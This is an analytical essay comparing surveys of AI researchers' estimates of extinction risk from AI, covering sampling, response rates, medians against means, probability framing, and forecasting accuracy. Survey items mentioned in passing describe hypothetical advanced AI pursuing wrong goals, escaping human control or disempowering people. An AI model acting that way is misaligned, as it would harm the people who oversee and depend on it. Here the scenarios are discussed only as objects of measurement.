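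A hypothetical researcher expects superintelligence in about 40 years, thinks it will probably turn out well, and sees a 5% chance that it ends in catastrophe. In Etzioni's poll, she would choose "more than 25 years" and be counted among the 92.5% who supposedly see no threat. Generation Lab would count her among the 72% who are optimistic. In the survey by Michael's team, her answer would depend on whether she considers a 5% chance plausible. In the AI Impacts survey, she would be among the 58% whose answers were reported in news about human extinction.

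## Why an open question gives a different picture

The surveys covered so far gave respondents something to react to, such as a danger, a date or a list of options. In their 2024 survey at University College London (UCL), O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked researchers to name their greatest worry about AI in their own words. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Karanam, the team's main coder, asked in the title of her article whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI, and answered, "Our survey suggests not".

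The survey shows that few researchers worry most about extinction. But the open question didn't call for probabilities, so a researcher who sees a serious chance of extinction could still have named another worry.

### How the UCL team found its respondents

O'Donovan and colleagues drew their survey sample from arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, which gave them 165,226 authors. They e-mailed a random sample of 99,516, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

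The UCL list is much broader than that of AI Impacts, which wrote only to people who had published at six leading venues. It includes scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. Even so, 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct because they measure different things. The table compares response rates for the UCL survey and the 2023 AI Impacts survey, each calculated as a share of all the addresses the team wrote to, including those that didn't work.

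| Who counts as having responded | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started or opened the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Everyone who completed it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Everyone whose answers the team analysed | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

In every row, the AI Impacts rate is between two and just over three times as high. When Grace compares 4% with her own 15%, she uses the last row for both surveys but leaves out the addresses that didn't work.

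### What the researchers wrote

Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, 3,718 answered the open question. The team tried to sort the answers with topic-modelling software but found the result unhelpful, so they sorted them by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, or codes. After discussion, the team settled on 51 codes and assigned up to three to each answer.

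The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, behind hype (5.1%), and 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them.

The published shares add up to about 137% because many answers received more than one code. An answer that mentioned both fake news and extinction, for example, would count under both misinformation and existential risk. The 3.4% is therefore the share of answers that mentioned existential risk at all, and the share that mentioned only existential risk may be smaller.

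However, the team coded several related topics separately from existential risk: alignment and control, which means keeping AI in line with human values and under human control (4.0%); advanced AI (2.0%); unspecified fears about safety (1.6%); and disempowerment (1.0%). The AI Impacts extinction questions count permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and one version is about losing control of AI, so any comparison with them should include some of these answers.

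Together, these five codes cover at most 12% of answers, and only if no answer received more than one of them. That would be more than the share that mentioned malicious use, but not every such answer describes a catastrophe. One person whose answer the team coded as alignment and control was worried about high-stakes decisions made with AI that might not share our interests, which could refer to a bad hospital policy or to human extinction. A fair comparison would also merge the codes for how people use AI, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Regrouping can therefore raise the share worried about advanced AI to perhaps one in ten, but people's use of AI remains a much more common worry.

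Some of the answers about malicious use may also concern catastrophes. A researcher who fears that terrorists will design a virus with AI could well have written "bad actors", and Karanam notes that few of the people who mentioned misuse described a specific case. But at least one person in this category wrote that superintelligent AI going rogue was not the worry.

With 3,718 answers, the margin of error on the 3.4% is about 0.6 percentage points. The coding matters more, because a different reader who moved half of the alignment and control answers to existential risk would have raised the existential risk share to 5.4%. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories, and the team does not report having a second person code the same answers independently.

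### A top worry is not a probability

A researcher can give human extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she sees misinformation every day and thinks of extinction as remote. She would count among the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome in the AI Impacts survey, and among the 97% who didn't mention existential risk in the UCL survey. Similarly, a man who puts his chance of dying of heart disease at 30% may say he worries most about the rent, because it is due on Friday, he can do something about it, and he has lived with the thought of heart disease for years.

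The UCL survey itself shows that many researchers can be concerned about a risk that few of them mention on an open question, so the 3.4% of answers that mentioned existential risk don't show a lack of concern about extinction. Only 3.8% of answers mentioned inequality, yet O'Donovan and colleagues report that a large majority of the same respondents worried that AI's harms and benefits would be unequally distributed. When respondents chose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, 77% picked misinformation and fake news, according to Tech Brew (2025). That is almost nine times the share who mentioned misinformation in their own words.

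A better argument for Karanam's conclusion is that extinction is so much worse than anything else on the list that a person who really believed in a 10% chance of it would surely put it first. If the UCL respondents held the same views as those in the AI Impacts survey, and everyone who mentioned existential risk was among the 38% who saw such a chance, more than nine in ten of that 38% still named something else. Even counting all five related codes, at least two-thirds named something else.

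The comparison is sharper for people with very high estimates. In 2022, 50 of the 559 people who answered AI Impacts' impact question, or 9%, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance. It is hard to imagine someone who sincerely believes this naming hype as their biggest worry. The 3.4% is well below 9%, but the 12% is above it.

This is some evidence that researchers feel less dread than their percentages would lead one to expect. It isn't decisive, because the two teams asked different people at different times. The impact question also had no deadline, and "extremely bad" can mean something short of extinction. People also don't generally rank their worries by multiplying probability by severity.

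Answers to AI Impacts' question about Stuart Russell's argument show a similar gap between importance and urgency. In 2023, most respondents rated the problem it describes as at least very important, but Grace and colleagues report that they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

Another possible explanation for the 3.4% is that many researchers don't expect AI to become powerful enough to threaten humanity. The UCL team asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, without defining the term. It usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Of the respondents, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% mentioned worries about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Belief in AGI therefore makes a difference, but the great majority of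 believers still named something else.

The same result is in some tension with another conclusion by O'Donovan and colleagues, that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. They take the phrase from the title of a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Worrying about how people use AI today is consistent with that view but does not imply it. A respondent who worries about deepfakes and thinks AGI is inevitable may not consider the technology normal at all.

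### The eleven scenarios in the AI Impacts survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey contains its own evidence about priorities. In it, 1,345 people rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% rating it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion, at 79%.

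When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe came seventh. A less violent version, in which such systems gain great power and people end up with less say in decisions, came tenth.

The table sets these ratings beside the UCL answers on similar themes. The categories don't match exactly, so only large differences mean anything.

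| Theme | UCL, share of answers mentioning it as the top worry | AI Impacts, share rating it a substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 8.8% | 86% |
| Harmful use | 10.6% (malicious use) | 73% (dangerous groups make powerful tools) |
| Inequality | 3.8% | 71% |
| Work | 7.1% (impact on jobs) | 47% (automation leaves most people economically powerless) |
| Advanced AI with the wrong goals | 3.4% (existential risk) and 4.0% (alignment and control) | more than 30% (it causes a catastrophe) |

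The UCL shares are far lower in every row, because a person can be seriously concerned about many things but can put only one or two of them first. The order is broadly similar, and both groups worried more about people using AI to deceive or harm others than about AI escaping control. These AI Impacts respondents were also due to estimate the chance of an extremely bad outcome, and the median in the whole sample was 5%. The AI Impacts survey therefore contains both the picture in the news headlines and the one in the UCL survey.

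The UCL result contradicts only the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, which the AI Impacts results did not support either. The two surveys would conflict if the AI Impacts respondents had rated catastrophe from wrong goals highest while hardly anyone in the UCL survey mentioned it. In that case, at least one of the samples or questions would have to be badly misleading.

The ratings can't show why people found a scenario concerning. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents might have judged it especially disastrous, especially likely, or both. The ratings also don't show that researchers think the public worries too little. When AI Impacts asked another group in 2023 how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many researchers evidently think that much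 of this concern is misinformed, even though the typical respondent would not rule out a catastrophe.

Asking the same people both questions would settle more than comparing different surveys. AI Impacts could ask a random group of its respondents to name their greatest worry before showing them any list of dangers, then ask them the usual questions. The answers would show what people who put the chance of extinction at 10% or 50% worry about most, and how many people who name misinformation also see a real chance of extinction.

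### What each team says about the other's survey

Grace published her criticism through AI Impacts on 31 October 2025, before the full UCL paper came out. The UCL team had already published a first report on the same data, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Grace noted that the UCL sample was 53% larger than hers but considered the method worse in most relevant ways. She cited the lower response rate, the lack of reported efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, the unclear choice of whom to survey, and the exclusion of 20% of completed surveys.

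The 2026 paper largely answers her complaint about transparency, since it describes the arXiv categories, the dates and the random selection of authors. It also says that the team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. That leaves 1,058 completed surveys without consent, an oddly high number that O'Donovan and colleagues do not explain. Perhaps the software sent people who clicked "no" straight to the last page and recorded their surveys as complete, in which case the team discarded no opinions.

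Her point about non-response stands, since the team reports no comparison between people who replied and people who didn't. But any bias would have to be very strong to change the main result. If researchers who would mention existential risk had been a third as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would still be only about 10%.

O'Donovan and colleagues complain that some widely reported surveys of AI researchers had poor designs or small samples, and in a footnote they recommend Grace's reply on the methods of both surveys as "an interesting response". Their main objection to the AI Impacts survey is that probabilities hide how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are. Their open question does reveal diversity, since no category reached 11%. It is less useful for showing uncertainty, because a respondent could write "massive unemployment" whether they were almost sure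 it would happen or thought it a remote possibility.

The open UCL question also makes respondents assume something, namely that some aspect of AI worries them. The few who wrote "nothing" had to reject that premise to give their opinion. Dietterich made a similar complaint about AI Impacts, that it makes respondents assume HLMI will exist.

### Surveys that did not ask about extinction

Three other surveys help show where extinction fits among researchers' attitudes, but the results below don't measure how likely researchers think it is.

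Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists in the United States in spring 2022 and published their analysis in 2025. They asked about the risks and benefits of AI and used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were simply positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Among the public, 21.2% were ambivalent and 25.3% sceptical. With so many scientists ambivalent, it is less surprising that nearly half of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

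*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,013 experts in the United States by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Yet 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 25% for job loss. False information is therefore near the top of the experts' concerns in this survey too, while the report has no section on extinction.

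Pew Research Center drew its sample from 21 conferences, including FAccT and AIES, the two ethics conferences whose absence from the AI Impacts list Margaret Mitchell criticised. It e-mailed 7,933 people, about 13% of whom were included in the results. After a trial mailing produced very few replies, Pew rewrote the e-mail to emphasise the importance of the topic, unlike AI Impacts, and later added a $25 payment. An e-mail like that may attract people with strong views about AI, and Pew warns that the results represent only the experts who responded.

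The third survey covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and that 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. As with Etzioni's poll on superintelligence, doubt about the route to advanced AI gives little information about the danger.

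## What the stated percentages mean

Researchers who give extinction a 10% chance may not mean the figure literally if most of them name something else as their greatest worry. A respondent who types 5% may have weighed the evidence, or may only want to say that a catastrophe is unlikely but possible. The same answers can also produce very different headlines depending on which average is used.

### How 5% and one in six come from the same answers

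In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general extinction question. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, or about one in six. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed these answers and found that they ran all the way from 0% to 100%. The middle 90% of them stretched from 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points. (Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, which gave a median of 10% and agreed with each other far more than the researchers did, probably because they echo what people have written.)

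Because a probability can't be lower than zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean indicates a lopsided distribution, with many answers near the bottom and a long tail of high ones. About one respondent in twenty, or some 66 people, gave 70% or more. Their answers alone add at least 3.5 points to the mean (5% of 70), more than a fifth of it. Most of the rest comes from other people who answered 10% or more. If the 53% who answered below 10% gave 2% on average, the remaining 47% must have averaged about 32%.

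The 2022 impact question had a similar tail. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%, while the mean was 14%. At least 4.5 points of that mean came from the 9% of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 50% chance. Grace (2023) plotted every respondent's answer to the question side by side in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* and warned that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

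Very little of the gap between the median of 5% and the mean of one in six is due to chance. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the margin of error on the mean is about 1.2 points. Both figures are accurate, but a claim about "the typical respondent" requires the median, and a claim about respondents "on average" requires the mean.

### Three ways to summarise ten answers

Suppose ten researchers answer 0.1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 5%. The answers add up to 164.1, so the mean is 16.4%. These invented figures have nearly the same median and mean as the real ones.

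Some analysts of forecasts prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 5% chance has odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and a 50% chance has odds of 1. To combine the ten answers, the analyst multiplies their odds and takes the tenth root of the product, which is 0.057. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*), so the combined probability is 5.4%.

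The table shows what happens to each summary when one of the ten people changes their answer.

| Change to the ten answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| 70% becomes 99% | 5% | 19.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a million | 5% | 16.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 5% | 16.4% | 0% |

The median stays the same however high the estimates above it are, so anyone who relies on it is assuming that it doesn't matter how worried the more worried half are. The mean is the right summary for someone who thinks one respondent is correct but has no idea which, because picking a respondent at random and adopting their estimate gives an overall probability equal to the mean. The difference between one in a thousand and one in a million hardly affects the mean, because both are close to zero.

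The geometric mean of odds treats that difference as equal to the one between 50% and 99.9%. This makes sense if people have estimated tiny probabilities carefully. But the method works poorly for the AI Impacts answers, because at least one respondent in twenty entered 0% on the general extinction question, and a single zero makes the result zero. An analyst would have to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, and the choice would affect the result. In the example, replacing a zero with one in a thousand gives 5.4%, and replacing it with one in a million gives 2.8%.

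### Round numbers

People estimating a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50%, and survey researchers call the resulting clusters heaping. Because of heaping, "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" can describe very different shares of the same group. If 47 out of 100 people answer 10% or more, and 15 of them answer exactly 10%, only 32 answer more than 10%.

Grace and colleagues use both phrases in the journal paper for the same results on the three extinction questions. "At least" is almost certainly right for all of them, since the chart that shows them is labelled "10% or higher". The number of respondents who answered exactly 10% matters more than the wording error. The team has published its anonymised data, so anyone who wants to quote a share above 10% can count those answers.

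Heaping also makes the median look more precise than it is. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), which introduced a study of long-range predictions, pointed out that the margin of error on a median depends on how tightly the answers cluster around it, not on how far the rest are spread. If many people round to 5%, a second sample of researchers would probably have a median of 5% too, even if researchers can't tell a 5% risk from a 3% or 8% risk.

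Clusters of answers can also come from confusion. In another part of the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much funding, research effort or other inputs. Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. Misunderstanding could also explain some of the 0% and 100% answers on extinction, though those questions are much simpler.

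### Whether 5% stands for something far smaller

A more damaging possibility is that people write 5% when their real estimate is thousands of times lower. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace describes the worry that respondents may have little practice with probabilities, and that being asked for one may make them think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. They may then enter a small whole number for a risk that would be better put at 0.01% or even 0.000001%.

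The main evidence for this comes from an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, published in 2023. They surveyed 912 college graduates as a sample of the educated public. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, Karger's team showed people from the same sample ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The participants then estimated the same risks by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI had fallen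 by a factor of 600,000.

Nobody can believe both that AI has a 1 in 50 chance of killing everyone and that the chance is 1 in 30 million. Most likely, many of the graduates thought extinction was improbable but had no settled number in mind, so they took their idea of an improbable number from the form in front of them. That might be 2 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, or one in many millions after reading about lightning and presidents.

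Karger's team changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about which had more effect. One thought that a list of very rare events would lower the answers more than the format would. Another expected the format alone to lower them, because people mostly see odds used for unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events that could go either way, such as elections. They discussed a replication that would separate the two effects, in which one group would see the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another would see only fairly common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

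The lower answers are not necessarily better. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how people understand numbers, advises against using the "1 in x" format for comparisons. Readers may look at the second number and think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance. The format also lets a participant who wants to express "extremely unlikely" add as many zeros as they like, each of which divides the estimate by ten.

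The percentages may be too high for a different reason. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about what should follow Karger's forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute explains that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. If this is true of AI researchers, asking them about extinction could raise their estimates, whatever the format of the question. The institute planned to look for better ways of asking about such events.

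### Grace's replies

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the AI Impacts answers have this problem. One is that a person whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This is a good argument against the idea that respondents rounded a tiny number up, especially since a quarter of those who answered the impact question in 2022 entered zero. But the graduates in Karger's experiment probably didn't start with a tiny number. A respondent who starts with the words "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" could naturally translate them as 5%, but not as 0%, which would rule it out.

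She also asks whether 10% means less than 2% if 5% means less than 1%, and what 50% would then mean. It would be odd for many researchers to hold real estimates above 10% and for hardly anyone to hold one near 5%. This is her strongest argument, because it limits how much the survey's result would change even if she is wrong about the 5% answers. On the impact question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. So about 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%. If all of them meant a minuscule chance, there would no longer be a majority, but the 38% would remain.

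Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that changing them would not affect the median and would hardly affect the mean. Even if 30% of respondents had written 1% and all of them meant zero, the mean would fall by only 0.3 points.

Grace says the effect in Karger's experiment is extreme and surprising, and that as far as she knows researchers have observed it only once. Even if it turned out to be common, including among people with a lot of quantitative training, someone would still have to show that the lower answers were more reliable. That is a fair reason not to replace 5% with one in 30 million, but it is a weaker defence of the 5%, because nobody has shown that the percentages are more reliable either.

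Finally, she argues that if reading a few examples of rare events could permanently cut someone's estimate by a factor of several hundred thousand, people who keep thinking about AI should come across such examples and lower their estimates a great deal. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates. But worry may have led them to think about it more, and someone can read about AI for years without comparing its dangers with rare events such as lightning strikes. The result still makes it less likely that the 5% is only a beginner's mistake. AI experts in Karger's tournament had months to consider their forecasts and still gave a median of 3%, although they too answered in percentages.

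Grace and colleagues suggest that training in mathematics may protect AI researchers from swings as large as those among the graduates. It probably helps, but some of the survey data suggest that it doesn't always prevent mistakes. On the questions about dates, about 200 of the 2,752 people whose answers the team checked (about 7%) gave probabilities that fell with time. Such an answer might give AI a 50% chance of reaching a milestone within ten years but only a 30% chance within twenty, which is impossible. Most researchers avoided this error, but doing so doesn't require advanced mathematics.

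The next survey could easily test this objection directly. The team could randomly divide respondents into four groups, with two answering in percentages and two in the 1-in-X format, and show one group of each pair a list of rare events beforehand. With as many respondents as in 2023, each group would have about 650 people. If the median in all four stayed between 1 in 10 and 1 in 50, the objection would fail. An effect much weaker than the one among the graduates could still greatly change the estimates, since a drop by a factor of 1,000 would turn 5% into 1 in 20,000.

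### Whether 50% stands for "don't know"

High answers may also be unreliable. People say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, as well as when they think two outcomes are equally likely. A respondent who has never considered whether AI could cause human extinction might therefore write 50%, and the analyst would record an alarming forecast. The Harvard poll by Kestin and Soares has the same ambiguity, since the median answer before the talk fell in the 40–60% range.

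On the general extinction question, answers of 50% that only meant "don't know" would affect the mean much more than the median. If one respondent in ten had answered this way, removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to 12.4% and the share answering 10% or more from 47% to 41%. The median would probably still be 5%.

On the impact question, a respondent who has no idea how to divide 100% among five outcomes might give 20% to each. That person would be counted among the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, even though they had no view about which outcome was more likely. Anyone can check the published data for this pattern, because five equal answers are easy to spot.

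A respondent who answers 50% to the extinction question may consider the two outcomes about equally likely or may be unsure. The survey software could ask everyone who enters 50% which they mean. An "I have no estimate" button would also help, as long as the team reported how many people chose it.

### Which results hold up

The table applies several of these possible errors, one at a time, to the general extinction question. The last column shows the share of respondents whose real estimate would be at least 1% under each error. In the published results, that share must be at least 47%, because 47% of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%.

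| Supposed error | Median | Mean | Share with a real estimate of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16.2% | at least 47% |
| Everyone who answered below 10% meant almost zero | almost zero | 11 to 16% | 47% |
| One in ten wrote 50% for "don't know", and their answers are left out | probably 5% | 12.4% | at least 41% |
| Everyone overstated the risk tenfold | 0.5% | 1.6% | 47% |
| Everyone overstated the risk 600,000-fold | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 3.7 million | 0% |

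Both averages can change a great deal, while the share of respondents above a low threshold barely changes in the first four rows. Answers of 20% and 90% both count as at least 1%, and someone who wrote 10% would still count if their true estimate were a tenth of that. A claim such as "more than four in ten respondents saw at least a 1% chance" is therefore safer than any claim about the average. It is also less dramatic, though most people would consider a 1% chance of human extinction very serious.

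A threshold works best if few people give exactly that number as their answer. At 3%, the share of respondents who answered "at least" the threshold would be nearly the same as the share who answered "more than" it, but many respondents answer exactly 5% or 10%. The team has mostly reported shares at those two thresholds. It has also reported that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes a probability above zero, so at least 64% did not rule out an extremely bad one.

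No threshold of this kind would hold if the error were as large as the one in the last row. For that row to apply, the researchers, including those who wrote 30% or 70%, would have to be as easily swayed as Karger's graduates, and the 1-in-X answers would have to be closer than the percentages to what they believe. Neither condition is likely, but nobody has yet tried the 1-in-X format on a large sample of AI researchers.

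## Whether AI researchers can judge the risk

A researcher who sincerely estimates a 5% risk of extinction can still be wrong. The estimate is evidence about the size of the risk only if AI researchers can judge that risk, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

### Building AI and predicting its effects

AI researchers know how to train AI systems and where those systems tend to fail. But whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on what companies release, what governments allow and what armies and criminals do with it. Grace and colleagues accept that the researchers they surveyed may know little about these non-technical factors, and they cite studies in which specialists forecast poorly.

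They still count AI researchers among the people best placed to guess. Professional forecasters usually know less about the technology, and people who study AI catastrophes for a living often chose the work because they were already worried. This is a good reason to ask AI researchers, but even the best-informed group can know too little to avoid being far off.

Dietterich's alternative, a reasoned analysis of each risk, also has difficulties. Researchers have built explicit models for an easier question, when AI will match people or transform the economy. The models that Grace and colleagues list have median dates of 2052, 2064, after 2100 and after 3000. A critic can at least dispute the assumption that produces a date after 3000, but a model's answer may be no more accurate than a guess.

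Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay on AI as "normal technology", think estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, whoever makes them. In a 2024 essay, they argued that forecasters can justify a probability mainly by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating from a well-tested theory. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no such theory, so the estimates rest on personal judgment, and giving them as percentages makes them look more precise than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

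Their argument is a good objection to treating 5% as a measurement, but it is less successful as a way to avoid estimating the risk. Some precautions, such as a long pause in AI development, would require large sacrifices and make sense only if the risk is substantial. A government that adopts only policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible will reject those precautions, just as it would if it had judged the risk to be small.

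### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Karger and colleagues compared AI experts with people who are good at forecasting in general. From June to October 2022, they ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats to humanity, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

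Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for long-run questions the tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, an analysis of the tournament, calls this "reciprocal scoring". It gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

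The table shows each group's median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as reported by Grace and colleagues.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10 to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49 to 10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00 to 4.03% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9 to 14% |

The participants were 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 general experts. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', although their intervals overlap slightly. Knowledge of AI can't fully explain this gap, because the nuclear and biological experts also gave a much higher median than the superforecasters. People who study catastrophes may understand them better, or they may have chosen the subject because they find catastrophes plausible.

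There is also some doubt about who counted as an AI expert. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) notes that the organisers invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert, although he was not one. He later co-wrote the paper on the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. One mistaken invitation doesn't show that the group included many non-experts, but even a few could shift the median of a small group. Only nine domain experts answered a separate question about the date of advanced AI.

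The AI experts' 3% is close to the 5% median from the AI Impacts surveys, but this doesn't confirm either figure, since both could contain the same error.

### Which group predicted AI progress better

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the organisers scored them in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the results concerned how well AI would do on tests. Three were benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What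 did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. This is the best available evidence that knowing the field helps, but it covers only four outcomes, which all depended on the same rapid progress in language models. On climate technology, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but they were further from the truth. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million.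 The experts may have done better on AI simply because experts expect a lot of progress in their own field.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than members of the public, but they did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts do. In a survey that began in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

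### How the surveys' own forecasts turned out

The AI Impacts surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be scored. Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 answers on 32 tasks in February 2023. By his estimate, the researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be possible by then, and he judged that 10 were.

He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged across the tasks. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, or 1.5 times as close.

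This shows that in early 2023 the researchers had the overall pace about right, but not that they knew which tasks would come first. A person who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies about 9 successes, would have scored 0.22. Levermore tested whether the researchers knew the order by randomly shuffling their forecasts among the tasks. The shuffled forecasts scored much worse, at 0.31, but he shuffled them only once. He also says that his judgments were partly subjective and that the true number of successes could be anywhere from 7 to 15. If it was 15, the researchers had been much too cautious.

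The next table compares some of the forecasts with later events. Each forecast is the year by which researchers gave the task an even chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

| Task, with the conditions that matter | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players on new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2020 (2016 survey) | Not met by February 2023 |
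| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | about 2022 (2016 survey) | Not met by February 2023 |
| Write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 (2016 survey) | Met by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 (2016 survey), by 2033 (2023 survey) | Perfect scores at the similar Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026 |
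| "Routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals, and also think of the theorems | 2066 (2016 survey), 2045 (2023 survey) | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but people posed the problem |
| Solve a long-standing problem from a list "without more input from humans" | 2050 (2023 survey) | The same proof, but a mathematician guided the search |

The outcomes for February 2023 are Levermore's judgments. The 2023 forecasts come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues.

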